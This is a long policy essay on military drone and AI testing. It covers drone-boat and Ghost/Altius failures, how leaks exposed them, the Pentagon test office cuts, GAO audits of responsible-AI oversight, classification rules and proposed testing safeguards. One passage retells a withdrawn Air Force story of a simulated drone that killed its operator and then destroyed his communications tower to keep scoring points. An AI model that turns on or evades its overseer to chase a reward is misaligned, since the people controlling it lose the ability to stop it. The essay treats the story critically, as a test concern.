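In the war in Ukraine, both drones faced an enemy that exercise controllers could not restrain. Anduril sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones there early in the war. Four people told Reuters that the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and a person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at first. It redesigned the drone with Ukrainian feedback and delivered the Ghost X to the front in December 2023. This is the best example of the company's method working, although it relied on soldiers at war to find the fault.

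Reports about the Altius conflict. People who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* said that soldiers of Ukraine's security service stopped using the drones in 2024 after theirs crashed and missed their targets. Britain's defence ministry, which had arranged a £30 million contract for more of them, told Reuters in 2025 that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with its drones. Both reports could be true, since the two forces used the drones at different times and probably against different targets. But a ministry that has bought a weapon has an interest in its success, and a country that depends on donors has reason to be polite about what it receives. Soldiers choosing a weapon for their own use have less reason to overstate how well it works, so their decision to stop using the Altius is strong evidence against the version they had.

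Ukraine's armed forces would not comment on performance, citing state secrecy laws. Taiwan's army confirmed that it received 131 Anduril drones in 2025 but also declined to discuss how well they worked. These refusals are easy to defend, because Russia and China would want the information. But they also mean that each country that buys the drone must discover its faults separately, unless governments share results privately.

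Public evidence from allied trials is mostly favorable. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026) is an Anduril press release about an event with Australian, British and American underwater technology. The company says that seabed sensors “repeatedly” detected a robotic submarine and passed its position to an operator within seconds. That wording doesn't give a success rate, since it could describe five detections in five attempts or five in fifty.

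### How the failures became public

The armed forces did not announce any of these failures first.

| Failure | Record made at the time | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X crash, January 2025 | Video | Instagram account run by an Army veteran | Weeks at most |
| Idle boats, May | Sailors' follow-up report | *Wall Street Journal* reporters saw it | Six months |
| Capsized towboat, June | Safety investigation | Sources told DefenseScoop | About a week |
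| Collision, July | Videos | Reuters obtained them | About a month |
| Showcase faults, August | Not known | Participants spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* | About a month |
| Altius crashes, November | Air Force test summary | Reuters described it | Less than a month |

In at least five of the six cases somebody recorded the failure, so the early steps from failure to finding mostly worked. Engineers can fix a fault without the finding becoming public, and some of these faults seem to have had fixes before any reporter asked about them. But other units and foreign buyers, like the public, may have depended on the press to learn about the failures. The longest delay was for the May failure, which had the most serious written warning but no video and no accident in a public marina.

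Leaks are more likely to involve failures that look dramatic and sources with a grievance. Anduril complained that the stories about it seemed to share the same sources. A source's grievance affects which documents reporters see, though it doesn't make those documents false.

Suppose a drone crashes on 1% of launches, and its maker holds 100 test events a year with ten launches at each. The chance of two or more crashes at any one event is only about 0.4%, so a reporter who learned of such an event might conclude that the drone was far less reliable than its maker claimed. But the chance of at least one such event during the year is about 35%, and that event is the one most likely to leak. If the drone instead crashed on 10% of launches, about 26 of the 100 events would have two or more crashes, but a leaked summary of just one of them would look the same as in the first case.

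Anduril could settle the question by publishing how many times the Altius has launched and crashed. The company told Reuters that the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but gave no results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Flight hours are a poor substitute for those counts because a drone that crashes at launch adds almost nothing to the total.

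### A cardboard box and an imaginary drone

Two well-known stories about military AI differ in how well they hold up as evidence. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, tells the first in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers on a DARPA project spent six days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it. They then parked it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another walked up dressed in branches he had stripped from a fir tree. All eight reached the robot without being detected.

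The robot had learned from walking Marines, so it would probably have done well in a scripted test in which Marines walked towards it. The engineers found the weakness because they let the Marines choose their own methods, which required no props beyond a box and a tree. Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, so it is second-hand, and eight attempts against one early detector are weak evidence about the detectors that armed forces use now. However, the set-up is clear enough for anyone with a similar robot to repeat the test.

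The second story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission to attack, it killed the operator. After training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the operator's communications tower. News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied running such a simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

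Nobody has produced a date, a software version, a participant or a file from the supposed test, whereas the July collision left videos and a visible hull number, and the May failure left a report by four sailors. A suspicious reader could still take the withdrawal as suppression, since a real finding might have been withdrawn in the same way. Software that earns points for destroying targets could learn to get round whoever stops it, so Hamilton's story may describe a fault worth testing for. The story is not evidence that any system has done this, and officials who want to dismiss a genuine report can now point to a false alarm that fooled much of the press.

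### From trials to combat in 2026

Without waiting for a long record of trouble-free trials, the Navy went from four small drone boats to hundreds during 2025, according to Military Times (2026). It also created a career path for officers who specialise in unmanned systems, much as aviators had gained one between the world wars.

In 2025 a drone vessel called Lightfish made a 4,000-mile voyage across the Atlantic to Portugal while engineers watched through cameras and remote software, the Navy engineering centre NIWC Atlantic reported. That autumn, air and sea drones launched from one warship sank the retired frigate *Simpson*. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) notes that the exercise also showed that no one aboard had the dedicated job of coordinating the drones. The Navy acknowledged this openly, which was easy to do because the remedy was more specialist staff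 and no contractor was at fault.

In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that GARCs were patrolling in the war with Iran. Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, quotes a spokesperson as saying they had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles. That is an average of about five knots, whereas BlackSea gives the boat's range at 22 knots. The patrols are good evidence that the boats can keep running at low speed, but weaker evidence that they can avoid other craft at high speed. The figures also do not show how often a person had to take over. A source told Jeans that another GARC had become inoperable during a failed test in the region in the preceding weeks. The spokesperson declined to comment on testing setbacks.

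The Corsair, the type that apparently stalled in the July 2025 collision, did better in 2026. In June one recovered the two-person crew of an American helicopter that had crashed off Oman. On 12 July three Corsairs carrying explosives struck a submarine and ship maintenance site at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz, in the first American combat use of sea drones. These operations are some of the strongest support for the argument that early failures are a normal step towards a working weapon, although neither Saronic nor the Navy has publicly linked the 2025 stall to a particular repair.

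CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) gives the number of boats that hit the port, but not the number launched. The Aviationist (2026) notes that the military's video ends just after the explosions, so it does not show the damage. The raid also differed from the tasks that caused trouble in 2025. The boats had to reach a fixed target and explode, but they did not have to coordinate as a fleet of 30 or keep clear of friendly vessels on the way home.

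Five days later a GARC took part in sinking the retired assault ship *Peleliu* off Hawaii. It was the first time the Navy had used a GARC in a live-fire exercise. Operators can drive a GARC by hand or give it a target to follow by radar, according to *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026). The event alone therefore does not show how much the software did.

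Larger vessels are following. In January the Navy planned to begin deploying the *Seahawk* and the *Sea Hunter*, each nearly 135 feet long, within about a month. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* described preparations for the *Seahawk* to sail with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*. But *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported the first deployment of a drone vessel of this class only in late October.

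The Navy also invited seven companies to demonstrate medium-sized drone vessels at sea from the summer of 2026. Each company that passes the test receives $15 million and may compete for production orders (U.S. Navy, 2026). Each design must be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, with up to 25 tonnes of cargo. This demanding standard keeps the Navy from paying for vessels that cannot meet it. It also resembles the pass/fail test that sellers tend to prefer in economists' models.

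In CIMSEC's *Prototype Warfare*, published in November, Josh Richards argues that a long voyage proves the engineering but leaves other questions open, such as how commanders can use the vessel when communications get worse. Answering them would take repeated work alongside destroyers, supply ships and Marines, and Richards wants the Navy to give this kind of learning much more weight. The demonstrations were still unfinished when Richards wrote, but the Navy had already announced contracts with three companies on 29 September for 30 vessels at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per vessel*). Any fault that appeared in the remaining trials would be found after the first order.

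## Auditors' reports and the law on testing and secrecy

American law is meant to ensure that the largest weapon programmes are tested before the military places its main order. The armed services run operational tests through their own test agencies, but the Pentagon's test office must first approve the plan, and a service may build only a limited number of weapons until the tests end. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut most of the office's staff, and in July 2026 the office took its annual reports off its public website. Federal auditors have measured the staff cuts in some detail, but it is too early to know which faults testers have missed because of them.

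### What the test office can stop

Congress created the office in 1983, after the Senate backed the idea 91 to 5. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces the vote to the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and to test failures of the Sergeant York gun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) instead names the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier that was far into development before it had a full test programme. The Bradley certainly affected the office's later duties. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about its performance, and in 1986 Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing. This testing examines how well a combat-ready weapon survives attack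 and how much damage it does.

The office's director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so a service that dislikes a finding cannot remove it before it reaches them. The director's strongest formal power is to refuse to approve a test plan. A major programme cannot start its operational test without that approval, and it cannot go into full production until the test is done. This power directly addresses the problem in the persuasion models, where a sponsor gets the decision it wants by choosing the test. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said that staff checked whether each test had a sound design, whether the testers followed it and whether the data supported the conclusions.

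The director cannot cancel a weapon, order a repair or forbid a purchase after a bad result. The defence secretary acted on the office's conclusions about the Sergeant York, but a secretary is free to ignore them. When that happens, the office depends on publicity. William LaPlante, who ran the Pentagon's purchasing under President Biden, called the office “the hammer” because the services knew it would report their shortcuts to Congress. He doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had the influence to get a fault fixed. LaPlante and Zacharias both valued the office, but neither said how many faults the services had repaired because of its reports.

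The office's legal position is weaker outside the major programmes. No law explicitly requires it to oversee classified programmes or those on the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and purchases. Many autonomous systems are cheap and change quickly, and a military service that buys them in batches from several companies may never have a programme large enough to count as major.

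### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to drop any function that the law did not require. The order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He also ended its contractor support, between 100 and 200 people, within about a week. Published estimates of the overall cut range from about half to three-quarters of the staff, partly because some include vacant posts or uniformed personnel.

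The appendix to GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) breaks down the authorised civilian posts by subject. The breakdown starts from 89 posts instead of 126, so it must leave some out.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
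| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts. Critics who quote the figure of 30 tend to omit this. Ten of the 15 went to cyber, space and strategic weapons. The naval and land teams, which presumably handle most drone boats and ground robots, had 13 posts combined, down from 34.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Employees told the auditors that some programmes had ended or merged with others, and that the office had decided it no longer needed to oversee the rest, Breaking Defense reported. Only the removal of that last group reduced scrutiny, and the group's size is not public. Before the cuts there were about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post (265 ÷ 126). Afterwards there were 5.8 (173 ÷ 30), or 3.8 with the 45 posts of January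 2026. These ratios understate the change because they leave out the contractors who had done much of the analysis.

Action officers, the employees who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. A tester without that background might approve a drone trial with only token jamming, even though jamming caused problems for Anduril's early Ghost drones in Ukraine.

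In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million two years earlier to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that services might be using this faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The numbers don't show whether they were right, because they would be the same if the services only wanted to buy things sooner. Investigators could learn more by checking whether programmes tended to switch routes just before a difficult test.

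Hegseth's order also abolished the office's deputy director posts, and less senior action officers took over the work. The deputies had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the civilian equivalent of generals and admirals, which put them “on more equal standing” with the officers running weapon programmes. Psychologists' findings on bad news suggest that the loss of rank could matter, since it is harder for someone far junior to tell an admiral that a boat does not work. The deputies had also stayed on when directors changed, so they could remember what programme officials had promised to fix.

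For about two months, staff had trouble accessing past test results because the reorganisation interrupted a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that held the Pentagon's raw test data. Without old data, an action officer can't easily check a developer's claim that a fault affected only an earlier version of its software. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff must read or discuss the most sensitive material, which made classified programmes harder to oversee.

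### Would less testing mean faster weapons?

Hegseth's memorandum said that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that it was returning the office to the role Congress intended and placing more trust in the services. Some of this is reasonable, since the services have their own test agencies. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who thinks the office adds value, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown, that it was "burdensome" and that scaling it back might make sense. Zacharias agreed that the office did many jobs the law did not mention, such as spreading new testing methods, but said the services had nobody to take them over. He thought the cuts would probably mean that fewer failures were found.

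GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a December audit of testing policy, reports that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first working capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Programme managers often blamed problems that came up in testing, but GAO blamed the original plans, which tended to assume that the weapon would do well in its tests. By that account, faults found in testing reveal delays that optimistic planning had already caused.

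But GAO also found that testing in its usual form does little to speed up a programme, because it comes after engineers have settled most of the design. Air Force test officials said testers had historically not usually shared findings until they had signed the formal report, so engineers started fixing problems later than they could have. The testers were not hiding the findings, but the delay still kept them from engineers for weeks or months.

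GAO's auditors wanted testers to help write a programme's first plans, test repeatedly as the design changed, work with the contractor's digital models of the weapon and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies reflected these practices mainly for software and urgent purchases, but most of the money goes through the major and middle-tier acquisition routes. The auditors also examined the documents of eight current programmes and found no sign that the programmes had put the practices into effect.

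Access to digital models is especially important for autonomous systems, which meet far more combinations of conditions than any range can stage. Army testers told GAO that simulating their vehicle ranges let them run many more trials, including in weather that did not occur on the day of the live test. Yet the Pentagon's testing policies did not establish whether testers would get the contractor's models. Air Force and Navy officials said that testers rely on the programmes for money to buy digital tools. A programme short of cash can therefore end up with a less thorough test even if no one decided to weaken it.

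The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed in part with five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities, simplify test requirements and reduce test oversight. GAO did not assess that order. GAO's evidence supports involving testers earlier, which would probably take more of their time, and gives little support for employing fewer testers.

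Congress responded to the cuts with section 904 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year. It requires the secretary to request “sufficient” money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to provide for support from outside research centres. The word “sufficient” is the weak point, since a secretary who thinks the office does too much will also think it needs less money.

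In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. They also said the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13 recommendations from December and had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts. GAO itself was more cautious. In the audit's covering letter, it asked whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the Pentagon should run its own store of test data and give the office more secure space.

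The audit's most alarming statement came from the action officers, who said that troops are now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They are well placed to know, but they had also lost colleagues and taken on their work. GAO's summary does not name a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught, and since major programmes last a decade or more, such a case may take years to appear. Nobody has yet shown that the cuts will cause a failure on the scale of the Sergeant York, which cost about $1.8 billion, but one such failure would cancel out six years of the promised savings even before allowing for inflation.

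### AI projects under guidance that officials can waive

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that put the department on a wartime footing and called for an “AI first” force. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department would now treat as “operational risks”.

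The board cannot waive the operational test of a major programme, because a statute requires it. It has much more freedom with rules that exist only as policy, such as the six Responsible AI tenets that a deputy secretary issued in 2021. The tenets call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of how the Pentagon applies them, told NPR (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026) that the tenets were only a memo, though people building AI in the department understood them to be important.

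That review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), covered ten parts of the Pentagon, including all its armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command. GAO asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. GAO did not choose the ten projects to be representative of the 378 AI projects the department had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was higher.

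Six of the ten respondents said they had identified risks in using their project in operations, and the other four said they had not. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that seven expected to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment and three did not know whether anyone would.

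The four projects without identified risks may deserve the most attention. They may be at too early a stage to have anything to report, or nobody may have looked. A survey of people working on the projects cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it has the usual weakness of self-reporting. They responded between June and August 2025, before the new strategy, so their answers provide a baseline for judging its effects but no evidence of them.

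The Pentagon had few people to follow up such answers. The council that coordinates its work on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the Pentagon said they had problems during that time that colleagues elsewhere could have helped with. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the others. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

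Hegseth defended the priorities behind this in January, saying that the risks of moving too slowly “outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment”. He may be right about an assistant that drafts memos, where mistakes do little harm and a person will probably notice them. The comparison is harder for target recognition, because nobody can weigh the software's errors against the risks of delay without knowing how often those errors occur.

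### Four kinds of restriction

In one of the survey's more detailed answers, the Marine Corps said that the tools for checking AI against the tenets were not available on classified networks, where many of the most dangerous systems presumably run. In another, the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit. Officials or companies can restrict a test result in four main ways, each with its own rules.

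Classification is the most familiar form of legal secrecy. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets authorised officials classify information if they can identify or describe the damage that its release would do to national security. Information is confidential if its release would cause damage, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order lists the vulnerabilities of weapon systems among the information that officials can classify. Readers need a clearance and a work-related reason, so a tester on one drone programme has no automatic right to read about the same fault in another, a problem that cyber testers have faced for years.

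Special access programmes restrict information to a list of named people, and even people with a top secret clearance cannot see it unless they are on the list. The defence secretary and a few other senior officials can set up such a programme when the threat to particular information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it. This is a sensible way to protect a new stealth technique, but a short list may leave out the specialist who would have recognised a fault. The people on it have often worked on the programme for years and may have grown used to its problems.

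Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect or share only with certain people. Officials can apply the label without showing that release would damage national security, and many more officials can apply it than can classify information. In July 2026 the Pentagon told GAO that GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter, which Congress requires, was controlled information and that GAO could not publish it. In two decades of F-35 reports, GAO had never received such a ruling on any of its weapon-buying reviews, according to *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The United States was fighting Iran that year, and the number of F-35s fit to fly would be useful to an enemy, but it is less obvious why that would justify withholding the entire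 report.

Contractors can also keep information from the government itself. The government's right to see and use a company's technical data depends partly on who paid to develop the product. In 2025 President Trump directed agencies to buy commercial products where possible, which companies have usually developed with their own money. The policy should bring in new technology faster, but testers will probably have weaker rights to inspect what they receive unless the contract grants stronger ones.

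GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that none of the agencies systematically collected contract officers' lessons about which terms to demand. Pentagon officials said their policy did not require it. An officer who discovers too late that a contract gives no access to a drone's training data may therefore have no established way to warn whoever writes the next contract.

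A single record can fall under several of these restrictions. The log of a drone boat that went off course might be in a company's proprietary format, contain controlled performance figures and reveal the frequency of a secret jammer. Anyone who wants to share it must satisfy the company and at least two sets of government rules, and an official who is unsure can safely refuse.

### Why the ban on hiding mistakes is hard to enforce

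Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to “prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency”. People with access who believe a classification is improper are supposed to challenge it, and the order requires agencies to protect them from retribution. They can appeal to an interagency panel. Officials who break the rules can lose their authority to classify or face other penalties.

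The ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's purpose, and the findings that would most embarrass a programme are often those that would most help an enemy. Suppose a test report shows that a drone loses its way whenever an enemy jams its satellite signal. The report would embarrass the programme office and also help the enemy. An official who classifies it can truthfully cite the risk of helping the enemy, and nobody can prove that embarrassment decided the matter.

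Outsiders cannot challenge the contents of a document they have never seen, and insiders who could usually have a career in the same organisation. The penalties are also uneven. An official who releases a real secret may lose a job or go to prison, while one who classifies too much will probably face no consequences, so even a cautious person with nothing to hide would restrict too much. Van Riper marked his own memorandum about Millennium Challenge 2002 as secret and wanted people to read it, yet its release took more than two decades. A rule against bad motives would not have sped up that release. The order's ban also covers only classified information, so it would not have applied to the F-35 report.

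### The annual reports disappear

Congress tried to limit the problem by requiring a version that anyone could read. If the test office director's annual report is classified or controlled, the law governing the office requires the director to send Congress, at the same time, a version that is unclassified and “does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls”. That wording rules out the label the Pentagon put on the F-35 report. A separate law requires the Pentagon to post the reports it owes Congress on a public website.

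On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these unclassified reports. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a common access card, issued to military personnel, Pentagon civilians and some contractors. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The Pentagon called the removal “a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture”.

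POGO argues that this appears to break both laws. The Pentagon might reply that it met its duty when it first posted each report and need not keep old ones online forever, but that would be a weak defense for the most recent report and would not cover future ones. The removal was also incomplete, since on 17 August POGO could still open the files on the Pentagon's site by typing in their addresses. POGO has since put copies in a public archive.

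Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions by 26 August. On 31 August, Defense News reported that the collection was still closed to anyone without a card, and did not mention a reply.

Under the change, members of Congress still have a legal right to the reports, and officers and many contractors can open them with their cards, so the armed forces can keep learning from them. Journalists, independent researchers and small companies cannot open them, and neither can allied officials who may want to buy the same drone. The office also loses some influence, because LaPlante's “hammer” worked partly through the press.

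The office also moved its oversight list behind an access-card login. The list names the programmes the office watches and contains no test results, but the disclosure models suggest that the names are worth knowing even when the results are secret.

### What an enemy gains from a published weakness

The case for secrecy is strong when a report shows how to make a weapon fail. If 300 drone boats run the same software, publishing one fault could let an enemy disable all of them, and the Navy may need months to install a repair. The Pentagon is also right that AI has made it easier to combine scattered facts. One report might mention a shortage of spare parts, another a sensor that works poorly in rain, and a third the date of a software update. Software can now find and connect these details in minutes. The executive order already allows officials to classify a collection of harmless facts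 if together they reveal something that would damage national security.

The argument is much weaker for reports that have been public for up to 25 years. Any government that wanted them could have downloaded them long ago, and a foreign intelligence service can run its AI on its own copies. If the collection does reveal a dangerous pattern, the card is an odd way to protect it, since it gives a very large number of people access. The unclassified versions had also already been through a review meant to remove the most sensitive details. An enemy who reads that a drone broke down more often than its requirements allowed learns something, but not how to cause a breakdown.

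Keeping a weakness secret also loses its value if engineers don't use the time to fix it. Suppose an enemy has a 20% chance each year of discovering a weakness that hasn't been disclosed. If engineers fix it within a year, there is at least an 80% chance that the enemy never gets to use it. If they leave it for five years, the chance that the enemy has found it rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. By then, secrecy is more likely to be shielding the programme from questions than protecting the crew. Some of the programmes in GAO's cyber audit had left known weaknesses unfixed, so they were still open to the next test team.

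The test office's next annual report would normally come out early in 2027. Nobody will have an archived copy of it, so the decision about where to post it will matter more than the removal of the old reports.

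## What would protect adversarial testing

Most of the lost findings described so far never reached the people who write public reports, because planners left out a hard condition, controllers set a result aside or a company kept the logs to itself. Seven safeguards would each prevent one or two of these kinds of loss. Armed forces already use most of them somewhere, but nobody seems to have compared similar exercises with and without them, so the evidence comes from theory, from cases where a safeguard was missing, and from other fields, especially civil aviation.

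| Safeguard | Loss it would prevent | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criteria fixed in advance | Organisers redefine failure after seeing the results | Mostly theory | Less room to follow up surprises |
| Protected free play, with limits logged | Controllers script a failure away | Good for units, thin for machines | Range time and damaged equipment |
| Raw logs held by a third party | Data go missing, or people blame the wrong cause | Good, from accident inquiries | Storage, security and a higher contract price |
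| Second reporting line | One office blocks the news | Moderate | Friction with commanders |
| Protection for people who report | Witnesses stay silent | Good for aviation reporting, weak for military whistleblower law | Some careless people escape punishment |
| Duty to answer and retest | A finding sits in a file | Mostly cases where it was missing | Staff and range time |
| Unclassified summary by a set date | Other units, buyers and voters never hear | Moderate | Some help to an enemy |

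### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before a drone-boat trial, the organisers would write down what the boat has to do, what counts as a failure, how many runs they will make and in what conditions, and give a dated copy to someone outside the programme. Definitions matter most in cases like the Navy's May 2025 exercise, where the fail-safe worked but left boats drifting near other vessels. If the organisers had already defined idling within 200 metres of another vessel as a failure, there would have been little room to argue afterwards about whether it counted as one.

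They also need to set the number of runs in advance. A boat that fails on one run in ten will complete 30 clean runs in a row after about 226 runs on average. A sponsor who could choose when to start and stop counting could report those 30 runs accurately and leave out the rest.

The easiest way to get around this safeguard is to set undemanding criteria. US Joint Forces Command wrote down its measures of success before Millennium Challenge 2002, but those measures did not allow for rejecting the concept. Someone other than the sponsor should therefore approve the criteria, as the Pentagon's test office does with the test plans of major programmes. Fixed criteria can also discourage testers from investigating something odd they notice during a run. They can still investigate it if they report the extra runs separately.

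### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a drone boat completes 30 runs without a failure. If it fails on a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent of each other, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 runs this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A boat that fails almost one run in ten could therefore have produced this record. To show that the rate is below 5%, testers need 59 runs without a failure (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up). To show that it is below 1%, they need 299.

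The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose testers make 60 clean runs over six days, and the most likely fault depends on something that changes only from day to day, such as the weather or a configuration that engineers load each morning. The ten runs on any one day would then succeed or fail together. The testers would have only six independent results, which leave open a failure rate of up to 39%. Launching 30 boats at once with the same software creates the same problem.

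A software update also restarts the count. If engineers install a new version after 40 clean runs, the remaining 19 are the only direct evidence about the new version, and on their own they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14.6%. The earlier runs still have some value if the change was small and engineers can show what it did not affect, but the formula does not account for that.

When an enemy adapts, there is no longer a fixed failure rate to estimate. Once an enemy finds a radio signal that stops the boat, it will use that signal every time. Fifty-nine clean runs against last year's jammer are good evidence only about that jammer. Testers should therefore report both the failure rate in stated conditions and a list of the ways the opposing force made the boat fail.

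### Free play with a record of every limit

To get that list, organisers need to give the opposing force time to use methods of its own choosing. They might reserve two days of a ten-day trial in which it could jam the boats, confuse them with decoys or block their path. This free play should not share a schedule with anything that has a fixed date, because waiting aircraft and troops give controllers a good reason to cut it short. The US Pacific Fleet solved this by holding its revived Fleet Problems after ships had qualified for deployment.

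Controllers could still intervene, and a safety officer must be able to stop a run at once, since a drone boat can capsize another vessel. But each time, they would first record the result as it stood, then who intervened, when and why. In Millennium Challenge 2002, the control group would have had to write only a few lines for each ruling.

Free-play exercises, in which the enemy side can win, have regularly produced unwelcome findings about units, as at the National Training Center. There is much less evidence that free play finds faults in software, although the Marines who used a cardboard box to hide from a robot are an encouraging example. Testers would also need to repeat any interesting failure under controlled conditions to isolate its cause.

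A sponsor could evade the rule by weakening the opposing force before play begins, for instance by giving it only one old jammer or calling every inconvenient tactic unsafe. The opposing force's commander should therefore be able to add a signed account to the final report. An auditor could also count how many limits favoured each side.

### Who keeps the machine's logs

The log of limits shows what the controllers did, but explaining why a boat turned the wrong way requires the boat's own data. Such data can also correct witnesses' accounts, as they did in the *Vincennes* inquiry. A test range or a service's test agency could copy the data at the dock after every run, before the contractor's engineers touch the boat. It could then compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, and send the code to a second office. The contractor would still get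 a copy and could begin repairs that evening.

The government has to secure access in the contract, because buying it later can be expensive or impossible. In April 2026, GAO recommended that the Pentagon require its officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful terms on data rights and testing, and the Pentagon agreed. Contractors have legitimate trade secrets to protect, so the custodian might keep some files encrypted and open them only after a serious failure.

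Independent custody can break down for administrative reasons, such as the interrupted contract that kept the test office's staff from accessing old results in 2025. A contractor can also formally comply while recording too little, or hand over files that only its own software can read. The custodian should read a sample file before the trial begins, and compare the number of logs with the range's own record of launches.

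### When the sponsor would rather not know

Published advice on red teams relies heavily on a willing sponsor. In the British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (3rd edition, 2021), the sponsor sets the question, defines the scope and must be prepared to act on the findings. Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) lists the boss's support as the first good practice. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a set of training slides, advises managers to consider another kind of assessment if they are “not prepared for an extreme answer”.

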